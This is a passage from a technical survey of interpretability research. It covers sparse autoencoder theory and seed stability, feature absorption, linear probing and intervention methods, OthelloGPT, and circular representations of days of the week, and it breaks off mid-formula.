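Here $f(x)$ is the model's vector for $x$. The dictionary $A$ has size $M$, meaning it has $M$ columns, called atoms, each of length 1. The strengths in $z(x)$ are non-negative, and at most $K$ of them are non-zero, where $K$ is the description length. $A$ must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry condition, which requires a fixed $\gamma>0$ such that $\|Av\|\ge\gamma\|v\|$ for every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries.

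The postulate is nearly trivial if $M$ can be as large as we like. Given any finite set of texts, we can give each text its own atom, $f(x)/\|f(x)\|$. Then $K=1$, and the postulate holds for any network, even an untrained one. The only constraint is $\gamma$, which rules out atoms that are almost parallel (with $\gamma=0.1$, a cosine above 0.99). The postulate is substantive only if $M$ is much smaller than the number of inputs, so that different texts have to share atoms.

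The uniqueness theorem also requires $z$ to be *rich*. For every group of $K$ atoms, the inputs that use only those atoms must have lists of strengths that don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. With $K=2$, the pairs of strengths can't all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin. If "cat" were always twice as strong as "happy", the pairs would all lie on one line, and a single mixed feature could replace both.

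A rival dictionary $(B,u)$ with size $m$ and description length $k$ is *efficient* if it satisfies any one of these conditions:

- it has the same size and description length ($m=M$ and $k=K$)
- it has a shorter description length ($k<K$), whatever its size
- it is smaller and has less than twice the description length ($m<M$ and $k<2K$).

By Theorem 1, if $z$ is rich, any efficient rival that rebuilds every $f(x)$ exactly is the original dictionary with its atoms reordered. Earlier work had proved this for rivals of the first kind. Rivals of the other two kinds can't exist, because the original meets only the first condition. In the example with three directions in a plane, the three directions have $M=3$ and $K=1$, while the two axes have $m=2$ and $k=2$, so the factor of two can't be improved.

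The theorem also distinguishes between the two dictionaries for the XOR network. The dictionary by cases, with one entry for "exactly one input is on" and one for "both inputs are on", has $M=2$ and $K=1$, and it is rich because each entry is active on some input. The neurons' own axes make a dictionary of the same size that needs $k=2$, so it isn't efficient. But the network could equally well be counting its inputs, because Theorem 1 identifies the efficient dictionary for the activations and doesn't cover how the later weights use them. The lookup table is also the unique efficient dictionary for its texts, so uniqueness doesn't make a dictionary meaningful.

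Strictly speaking, no finite set of inputs is rich if $K>1$, because each list of strengths lies on its own line through the origin. A model with a limited context length has only finitely many inputs, so the theorem describes an idealised model. The proof would still work with enough inputs, but it would have to rule out about $10^{439}$ subspaces for a rival with 131,072 features, 128 of them active.

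### The matching argument

The proof first uses richness to compare subspaces. Every activation made from any given $K$ atoms must also be a combination of some $k$ of the rival decomposition's directions. There are only finitely many groups of $k$ directions, and richness means that finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces of the atoms' span cannot contain all these activations. The span of at least one group must therefore contain the atoms' whole span, which has $K$ dimensions, so $k$ is at least $K$.

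If $k=K$, the rival's group has the same span as the atoms. If two groups of atoms share only atom $i$, their spans intersect in the line through that atom, and the rival's two matching spans intersect in the line through one of its own directions. These lines are the same, so the rival contains atom $i$. The same argument applies to every atom, so the rival contains them all.

The hardest case is a smaller rival with $k<2K$. Peng and colleagues connect each atom to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. Any $s\le2K$ atoms together connect to at least $s$ rival directions, because the atoms are linearly independent. Any $K$ or fewer atoms together connect to at most $2K-1$ rival directions, because a single group of $k$ rival directions covers their span.

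Hall's marriage theorem lets us pair every atom with a different rival direction if every group of $s$ atoms, however large, connects to at least $s$ directions. If some group doesn't, the smallest such group has more than $2K$ atoms, and we can pair all but one of them because every smaller group meets the condition. Peng and colleagues use these pairs to join the group's atoms into a tree, in which each link stands for a different rival direction that connects to the atoms at both ends.

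We can cut out a piece of the tree with $2K+1$ atoms and $2K$ links, and colour its atoms black and white so that every link joins a black atom to a white one. One colour has at most $K$ atoms, but these atoms touch all $2K$ links and so connect to $2K$ rival directions, which contradicts the limit of $2K-1$. Every atom therefore has its own partner, so the rival can't be smaller than the original.

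For most choices of atoms, a smaller dictionary costs far more than twice the description length. Peng and colleagues also prove that for almost every $A$, a rival with $m>d$ needs

$$k\ge1+(d-1)\frac{M-m}{M}.$$

With 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary that is 10% smaller needs more than 300 coefficients. Trained networks may be exceptions, because the directions they learn aren't random.

### Finding the common features first

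An SAE doesn't meet the assumptions of Theorem 1. It may have far fewer entries than there are atoms, it rebuilds activations only approximately, and it learns from a particular collection of texts. Theorem 2, the *recovery principle*, covers this situation. Let $p_i$ be the proportion of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these proportions over all atoms except the $m$ most common. If a dictionary of size $m$ has a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every atom with

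$$p_i\ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some entry points in nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and more atoms qualify, starting with the most common.

The theorem assumes that exactly $K$ atoms are active on every input, that their strengths vary over the whole range, and that for any two atoms, each often occurs without the other. Peng and colleagues illustrate the last assumption with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk through the window every day. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which uses as many words as "tree" and "sidewalk" together, so they do better to keep the two ordinary words.

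If the dictionary has room for only one entry, the invented word "sidewalktree" can still give a lower error than either "tree" or "sidewalk". Let "tree" be $(1,0)$ and "sidewalk" $(0,1)$, and suppose half of all scenes contain both, a quarter only a tree and a quarter only a sidewalk. The average squared error is 0.25 with "sidewalktree", in the direction $(1,1)$, and 0.75 with either "tree" or "sidewalk" alone. With room for two entries, "tree" and "sidewalk" reconstruct every scene exactly. The one-entry result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an atom only if that atom is much more common than all the omitted atoms put together.

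That makes the guarantee weak. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, where $i$ is the atom's rank, the theorem guarantees about $\sqrt m$ atoms, which is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096, and the constant $C$ reduces that number further. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i$, as word frequencies roughly are, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the dictionary is large enough to hold most of the atoms. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction in simulations and expect that stronger theorems are possible.

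### Different seeds, different features

If a network has atoms, SAEs trained independently on its activations should at least agree on the common ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP block of the language model Pythia 160M. Both SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

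Only 42% of the features were shared across seeds, and the figure fell to 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B. In a comparison of nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. The paper concludes that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a list of the features that the model truly uses.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) earlier reported that SAE training was robust to the seed, based on two seeds at several layers and levels of sparsity. The design of the SAE accounts for some of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with the penalty on the sum of the coefficients than between TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest coefficients.

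*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured stability for each feature separately, using 96 TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if some decoder direction there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced that 10% only to about 8%. SAEs with the penalty and a similar number of active features were much more stable. In those, 81% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and 0.3% in at most 5%, but the SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. A dictionary that explains less of the variance can therefore be easier to reproduce, so stability alone doesn't show that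 the features are right.

The unstable features mattered less to the network. Because they were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features, but this still had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. They also found that the unstable features of different SAEs covered much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differed. By their measure, this subspace has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, compared with 80% for the subspace covered by the stable features.

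They reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so these data violate the condition on $A$ in the atomic theory, and no theorem guarantees a unique decomposition. A feature that appears in only some runs may therefore be an arbitrary direction within a subspace that SAEs find consistently. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that other mechanisms may also contribute in real models.

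### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its features. Bricken and colleagues (2023) described *feature splitting*, in which several specific features in a larger SAE replace one general feature in a smaller one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B that has one feature for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with an uppercase "L". This split does little harm because the two features together still cover the letter.

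*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that detects tokens starting with "S" quite well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one score, where 1 is perfect.) But this feature isn't active on the token "short", where a feature for the word "short" is active instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first feature's cosine. But it is about five times as strong on "short" as the first feature would be expected to be, so it adds about as much along the probe's direction as the first feature would. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant if Chanin and colleagues first projected the probe's direction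 out of the feature.

Absorption happens because it makes the SAE's coefficients sparser. Let "starts with S" be $(1,0)$ and "short" be $(0,1)$, both with strength 1 on the token "short". Reconstructing the activation from these two features takes two coefficients that sum to 2. If the "short" feature instead points along $(1,1)$, a single coefficient of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ reconstructs the activation, and the coefficient of "starts with S" can be zero.

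Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it became more common as dictionaries grew larger and sparser.

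This is a challenge for the atomic theory because "short" never occurs without "starts with S", which violates the assumptions of both theorems. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a third theorem for families of a parent feature and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. It shows that a large enough dictionary has a separate entry for each of the three features, active on nearly the same inputs as the feature itself. As before, the guarantee covers only families whose frequency is high compared with the total frequency of those left out.

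The theorem doesn't guarantee the directions. If child $j$ is active only when parent $i$ is, then

$$z_ia_i+z_ja_j=(z_i+\lambda z_j)\,a_i+z_j\,(a_j-\lambda a_i)$$

for any $\lambda$. Suppose "pet" is $(1,0)$ with strength 2 and "dog" is $(0,1)$ with strength 1. With $\lambda=1$, "pet" has strength 3 and the direction for "dog" becomes $(-1,1)$, but the sum is still $(2,1)$. Both features are active on the same inputs as before, so only the direction of "dog" is ambiguous.

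Setting $\lambda=-1$ gives absorption. The parent's strength becomes $z_i-z_j$, which is zero whenever the two strengths are equal, as they always are in the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues. Theorem 3 excludes this by assuming the strengths vary freely, so the child is sometimes stronger than the parent. The parent's new strength would then be negative, which a dictionary doesn't allow. The two results are therefore compatible. Which one applies to a given network depends on how the strengths of its general and specific features vary together.

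Peng and colleagues also expect splitting to be temporary. If the dictionary has one entry for the pet family, it learns a mixture that is active on all pets. With two entries, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no entry covers pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". The general feature should therefore disappear as the dictionary grows and later reappear. The general feature can also disappear if too few features are allowed to be active, because the mixtures need only one coefficient.

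### Testing the predictions

The theory thus predicts that many features in a small SAE will recur in all larger ones, that SAEs trained on different data will share the features that are common in both datasets, and that large SAEs will contain parents as well as children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts from 13 datasets, and raised the number of active features from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew.

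To test the first prediction, they compared each SAE with every larger one and made as many one-to-one pairs of directions as possible, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature persistent if it had a partner in every comparison. They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a different seed.

| SAE size | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in another seed, Gemini |
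|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAE persist through all five larger sizes. Matching features by the correlation between their strengths lowers this to 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. Raising the number of active features in the smaller SAE to 128 gives 58.7% and 63.6%. At 32,768 features, changing the seed loses almost as many Gemini features as changing the size, so much of the apparent instability across sizes may be instability across seeds.

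To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections: the full data, the datasets based on Wikipedia, the remaining datasets, and the two halves of a random split of the datasets. Any two SAEs for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. As a baseline, they compared the directions that principal component analysis (PCA) found in each collection. Most pairs of collections shared almost none of these directions (the median was 1%), and no pair shared more than 15%.

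The full data include all the other collections, so some of the pairs share texts, and the top of the range for SAEs may overstate the agreement between separate datasets. PCA is also an easy baseline to beat, because a small change in the data can rotate two directions that have nearly the same variance. Many principal components would therefore differ between datasets even if the underlying structure were the same.

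They tested the third prediction on the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the single SAE feature and threshold that detected it best on half of the data, then measured the F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average recovery was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features. But a larger dictionary offers more candidates for each category, which would improve recovery even if there were no atoms. To detect continents reliably, they had to embed the question "what continent is [city] in" instead of the city's name.

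Some parent features disappeared and then returned as the SAEs got larger. The best feature for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of words starting with "ab" in the SAE with 512 features, 24% in the one with 2,048, and 95% in the one with 131,072. But the dip vanished when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 active features. They accept that splitting may result mainly from too low a limit on active features. This fits their theory, but the return of the parents is then not evidence that size alone has this effect.

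### Other explanations for the matches

How strongly these results support the postulate depends on whether we would expect them even if it were false. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions practically never have a cosine of 0.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the SAEs share a model, a training method and often data. The texts also fall into natural groups, such as recipes or questions about calories. Any method that concentrates on frequent patterns might find the largest groups at every size, even if the vectors aren't sparse sums of atoms.

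Peng and colleagues also tested a more specific consequence of the theory, that common features should persist more often than rare ones. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features, a persistent feature was more common than a non-persistent one in 80 to 92% of comparisons. But most learning methods do better on common patterns, so this result doesn't distinguish the atomic theory from its rivals either.

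As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable features disappeared. Stability therefore reflects something the network learned, not SAE training alone. A more direct test for atoms would be to train SAEs on artificial vectors that have the same clusters and variances as real embeddings but no atoms. If these SAEs shared as many features with each other as SAEs trained on real embeddings do, the shared features would not be evidence for the postulate.

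The predictions are also hard to refute because they contain no numbers. The constant $C$ is unknown, so the theory doesn't predict whether 70%, 30% or 5% of the features should persist. It can also explain any unmatched feature as a rare atom or a mixture. Some unmatched features are certainly meaningful. For example, Paulo and Belrose found one that detects abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and it appeared in only one of two SAEs.

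A frequently active feature that repeatedly fails to recur across seeds would be stronger evidence against the theory. Paulo and Belrose report that a significant number of unshared features are active more often than the shared ones, but these could still be mixtures. Another test is whether agreement between seeds eventually rises as dictionaries grow, because if the number of atoms is finite, dictionaries large enough to hold them all should agree almost completely. So far, agreement has fallen with dictionary size in Pythia and in the Gemini embeddings.

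### From embeddings to the inside of a language model

An embedding is a model's final output, and users typically compare embeddings by their cosine similarity. A language model's residual stream instead carries intermediate results for later layers. A sparse description of a finished embedding doesn't show that these intermediate results have one too. It also doesn't show that a network computes with the description's atoms, because no later layer reads the embedding. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step.

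The seed studies suggest that the two cases may not be very different. At 32,768 features, 54.5% of the Gemini features had a match in another seed, compared with 42% in Pythia under a stricter rule that also required the encoder vectors to match. The absorption results are less encouraging. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in Gemma SAEs with 65,000 features than in those with 16,000, whereas the atomic theory implies that larger dictionaries should eventually recover the general features. They also found more absorption when fewer features were active, so these SAEs may simply have been too sparse. Training larger SAEs on Gemma's residual stream while raising the number of active features would test this. If the theory is right, the feature for "starts with S" should eventually activate on "short".

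## Testing whether a feature is linearly represented

A sparse autoencoder has to find features and their directions at the same time. Testing is easier when the researcher names the feature in advance, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. But the test is informative only if some result would contradict the hypothesis, and whether such a result exists depends on which version of the linear representation hypothesis we are testing.

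### The strong and the weak hypothesis

In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished two versions of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), the claim that networks represent features as directions. In the *strong* LRH, all the features a network uses are linear directions, while in the *weak* LRH only some need to be. Lee and colleagues point out that one counterexample refutes the strong version, but no number of counterexamples can refute the weak one. Its defenders can always reply that the hypothesis didn't cover the feature in question.

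Successful tests of individual features do not show that networks represent features linearly in general. Evidence about one feature is not evidence about another, and even features with the same name can differ. For example, one study of gender compared pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Results may also not apply to the new models that keep replacing the ones researchers have tested.

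The strong version has a loophole too. If we only call something a feature when a direction represents it, there can't be a counterexample.

### A definition that can fail

Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one specific claim at a time. The claim must name the model $M$, the location $l$ inside it, the distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and the feature, which is a function $y_f$ that gives the correct label for each input. It also needs a loss $\ell_f$, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $h_l(x)$ is the activation at $l$, the network has *formed* a linear representation of the feature if there are some $W$ and $b$ for which

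$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ell_f\big(Wh_l(x)+b,\;y_f(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, this means a linear probe has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$.

The network *uses* the representation if a specified intervention on $h_l(x)$ changes the output as changing the feature should. The network that computes $|x_1-x_2|$ has formed a linear representation of which input is larger but doesn't use it.

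How strict the definition is depends on the error tolerance, the inputs and the intervention. Suppose 1% of inputs have the feature. A probe that always predicts that the feature is absent has an error rate of 1%, so with $\varepsilon=1\%$ the claim is true of every network. In a layer with 512 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels to 513 activations in general position, so a claim about 500 inputs is nearly always true. The intervention must also be restricted, because replacing the whole activation with one from another input may change the output as required without testing any particular direction.

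### The steps of a sound test

The first step is to choose a label by a rule that doesn't refer to the activations. Otherwise, we could pick whatever the network represents linearly and call it the feature.

Next we fit a linear probe on some of the inputs and measure its error on others, which shows whether it has just memorised its training examples. The definition only requires that some linear probe works, so one failed probe doesn't refute the claim if a better one might exist. But training a linear probe with squared error or cross-entropy can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, so if the probe still fails with enough data and training, that is good evidence that no linear probe would do much better.

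Testing a probe on held-out inputs doesn't rule out memorisation, because the same words may appear in both the training and held-out sets. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to detect it. In a typical control task, each word keeps one arbitrary label throughout the data, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. A probe that scored 97% on the real labels and 95% on the control task would have a selectivity of only two percentage points, so its high accuracy could mostly reflect memorisation.

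We should also repeat the test on an untrained network with the same architecture. If a probe does equally well there, training doesn't explain its success. This might happen with pairwise ANDs, which a wide random layer makes linearly readable.

If the linear probe fails, a nonlinear probe can show whether the information is missing or encoded nonlinearly. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study by White and colleagues in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes. But a powerful probe may compute the feature itself instead of reading it from the activation. In the extreme case, it could recover all the moves of a game from the activation and replay them to find the position. Some researchers therefore also report how complex a probe is, or how much data it needs.

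The last step is to intervene, because the earlier steps don't show that the network uses the information. A successful intervention is good evidence of use, but a failed one is ambiguous. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets about its behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between pairs of training activations pointed in similar directions, and when the steering direction separated examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. Braun concludes that steering fails when one direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. A successful intervention also doesn't identify a unique direction, since seven types of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

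### OthelloGPT

The best-known test concerns Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They used 20 million games of random legal moves, and the network's input never included the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

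Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the range of error rates across the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

Training had clearly added information about the board, but a linear probe could hardly decode it. The network also used this information. When Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board. These results suggested a nonlinear representation.

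In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the colour of the player whose turn it is and the opponent's colour. Their linear probes for black, white and empty were 62 to 75% accurate, depending on the layer. With the new labels, accuracy started at 91% and reached 99% by the middle layers.

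A toy example shows how this can happen. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $s$ be 1 if I am playing black and $-1$ if I am playing white. The disc is black when $m=s$. If the activation is $(m,s)$, black discs give $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, while white discs give $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Black versus white is an XOR of two linear features, so no line separates the two classes, as in the earlier XOR example with inputs of $-1$ and $1$, even though $m$ is the first coordinate. Nanda, who first reported the result in the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, guessed that the original nonlinear probe had learned to compute this XOR.

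This also explains why the linear probes for colour reached only about 75% accuracy. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty. A probe that classifies the empty squares correctly and is at chance on the colour of the rest is right about $50\%+25\%=75\%$ of the time.

One of the controls looks faulty. Nanda and colleagues report that linear probes on an untrained network were 34 to 37% accurate, whereas the errors Li and colleagues report correspond to an accuracy of 71 to 73%. Always answering "empty" would be right about half the time, so the probes with the lower accuracy were probably badly fitted. A well-fitted probe for "mine" and "yours" on an untrained network would be a better baseline.

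The interventions partly make up for this. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at each layer. They then compared the network's top $N$ moves with the $N$ legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without an intervention and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated method. When Nanda and colleagues erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

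However, the network doesn't rely only on its board representation. In the second half of the game, it often computed the correct moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. It may have a simpler method for the endgame, when most empty squares are legal moves. It still uses the board representation in these positions, since changing it changed the predicted moves, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an intervention.

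Experiments on smaller versions of OthelloGPT show why we need to test separately whether a network represents a feature and whether it uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes could read the board about equally well from the first layer of networks with one, four and eight layers. Interventions showed that the choice of move depended on this information in the four-layer network but not in the one-layer network. Perhaps the one-layer network has too little computation left after that layer to turn a board into legal moves.

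### Relabelling as discovery or escape

OthelloGPT first looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, and became a standard example in its favour only because researchers changed the labels. A sceptic could object that researchers can always find some label that fits the hypothesis, since any direction defines a perfectly linear feature.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example from physics. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one neuron's activation equals the square of the distance between them. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

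Several facts about OthelloGPT count in favour of a discovery. The new label is simple, applies to every square and makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves. It also came from evidence other than probe accuracy. Nanda noticed neurons that were active on every other move, including one that detected a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and the reverse on even moves. He also reports that, in a separate discussion, Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

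Using this label, researchers then found that simple vector addition could edit the model's representation of the board, and that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves while others attend only to the opponent's. If someone had chosen the label merely to make the probe succeed, there would be no reason to expect either result.

Under Lee and colleagues' definition, the original claim stays false even if a relabelled version is true, because the two claims name different features. With a tolerance of 5%, the claim about black and white is false for OthelloGPT, while the claim about "mine" and "yours" is true from the third measured layer onwards. Relabelling is a problem only if someone uses the second result to deny the first, or tries many labels and reports only the one that worked. A label found by searching should therefore be tested again, for example with an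 intervention or on a different network.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that one direction can't represent. They define a feature as a function $f$ from some of the inputs to vectors with $d_f$ coordinates. To tell a genuinely multi-dimensional feature from several smaller ones, they rotate and shift these coordinates and divide them into two groups, $a$ and $b$. The feature is *reducible* if this can be done so that either

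- $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, $p(a,b)=p(a)p(b)$, or
- the feature is a mixture, which means that on some inputs it lies in a lower-dimensional space where $b=0$, and on the others it lies elsewhere.

Otherwise it is *irreducible*. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind of reducible feature, and dog breeds are an example of the second if each breed has its own axis.

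A feature whose values lie on a circle can still be reducible. Suppose the four seasons are equally common and sit at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Rotating them by 45 degrees makes both coordinates $\pm0.71$, with all four combinations equally common, so the feature splits into two independent yes-or-no features. Seven days on a circle can't be split this way, because two independent coordinates would arrange the points in a rectangular grid, and the only grid with seven points is a straight line.

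Strictly speaking, though, seven exact points are a mixture, because a line through two of them contains some of the points and misses the rest. The same is true of any finite set of points that don't all lie on one line. Engels and colleagues therefore measure degrees of reducibility with two indices:

$$S(f)=\min I(a;b),\qquad M_\varepsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}P\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Big).$$

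The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations. The mixture index $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of inputs whose feature vectors lie in a thin band around a single line, or around a hyperplane in more than two dimensions. An irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, seven equally common points spaced evenly on a circle have a mixture index of $2/7\approx0.29$. If each of the seven had its own axis, the index would be $6/7\approx0.86$.

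To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in SAE dictionaries by cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century formed circles in the right order. The days had $S=0.95$ bits and $M_\varepsilon=0.475$. Out of 1,000 groups, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th on a combination of the two indices. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable features.

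The SAEs found the circles without labels. This matters because a linear map can send the average activations for the seven days to seven points on a circle in any order, if those averages are linearly independent. When Engels and colleagues did train a probe to find a circle, they limited it to the five leading principal components of the activations, which are generally too few for a linear map to put the days in any order.

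They then tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did better on similar questions about months. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49, even though it also represents the days in a circle.

The intervention moved the day's point on the circle to the position of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this had almost the same effect on the answer as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. The plane of the circle therefore contains enough information for later layers to compute the answer. But the averaging removes any other copies of that information, so the test doesn't show whether the network normally uses them too.

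Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and found that its angle encodes the day. At layer 8, the plane from the SAE worked nearly as well as the trained probe. It shifted the model's preference between the two answers to $-2.01$, compared with $-2.58$ for the probe (more negative means further towards the new answer). Applied two layers earlier, the SAE plane still gave $-2.32$, while the layer 8 probe had practically no effect (0.03).

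### Whether a circle refutes the hypothesis

Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and the other days at intervals of about 51 degrees. Whether this circle refutes the LRH depends on which feature and which of the four versions of the LRH we mean.

If a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a unit circle, a linear probe can still answer "is it Monday?" without error. The projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. The same is true of every other day. Someone who trained only these seven probes would conclude that the representation is linear and not notice the circle.

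A linear probe can't recover the number of the day, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, because the output of any linear probe rises around about half the circle and falls around the rest, so it can't increase six times in a row. The displacement version also fails, because the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday both mean "one day later" but their directions differ by 154 degrees.

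Engels and colleagues describe the LRH as two claims, that each feature lies along a one-dimensional line and that activations are sparse sums of features. They dispute only the first. After an early version of their paper led to a debate about terminology, they clarified that the circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but nonlinear in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

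The circles refute the strong LRH if every feature must be a single direction and the day of the week is one feature. Counting each day as a separate feature avoids the refutation, but doesn't explain why the days are in order, or why "very late on Monday" falls on the side of Monday nearest to Tuesday in Mistral's activations. Allowing features to be subspaces also avoids it, but weakens the hypothesis. Without a limit on dimension, every feature qualifies, because the whole activation space is a subspace. Engels and colleagues therefore require low-dimensional, irreducible features that occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces and add up to the activation. They regard their evidence for this as preliminary, partly because their definition of irreducible is statistical and doesn't depend on how the network uses the feature.

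### Spirals and magnitudes

In 2025, other researchers found more complicated curves. According to Lee and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three language models represent the numbers in two-digit additions as a spiral, and Lei and Cooper found that Llama 3 70B represents the periodic table as a spiral.

A spiral can combine linear and circular features. For example, the curve

$$n\mapsto\big(n,\;\cos(2\pi n/10),\;\sin(2\pi n/10)\big)$$

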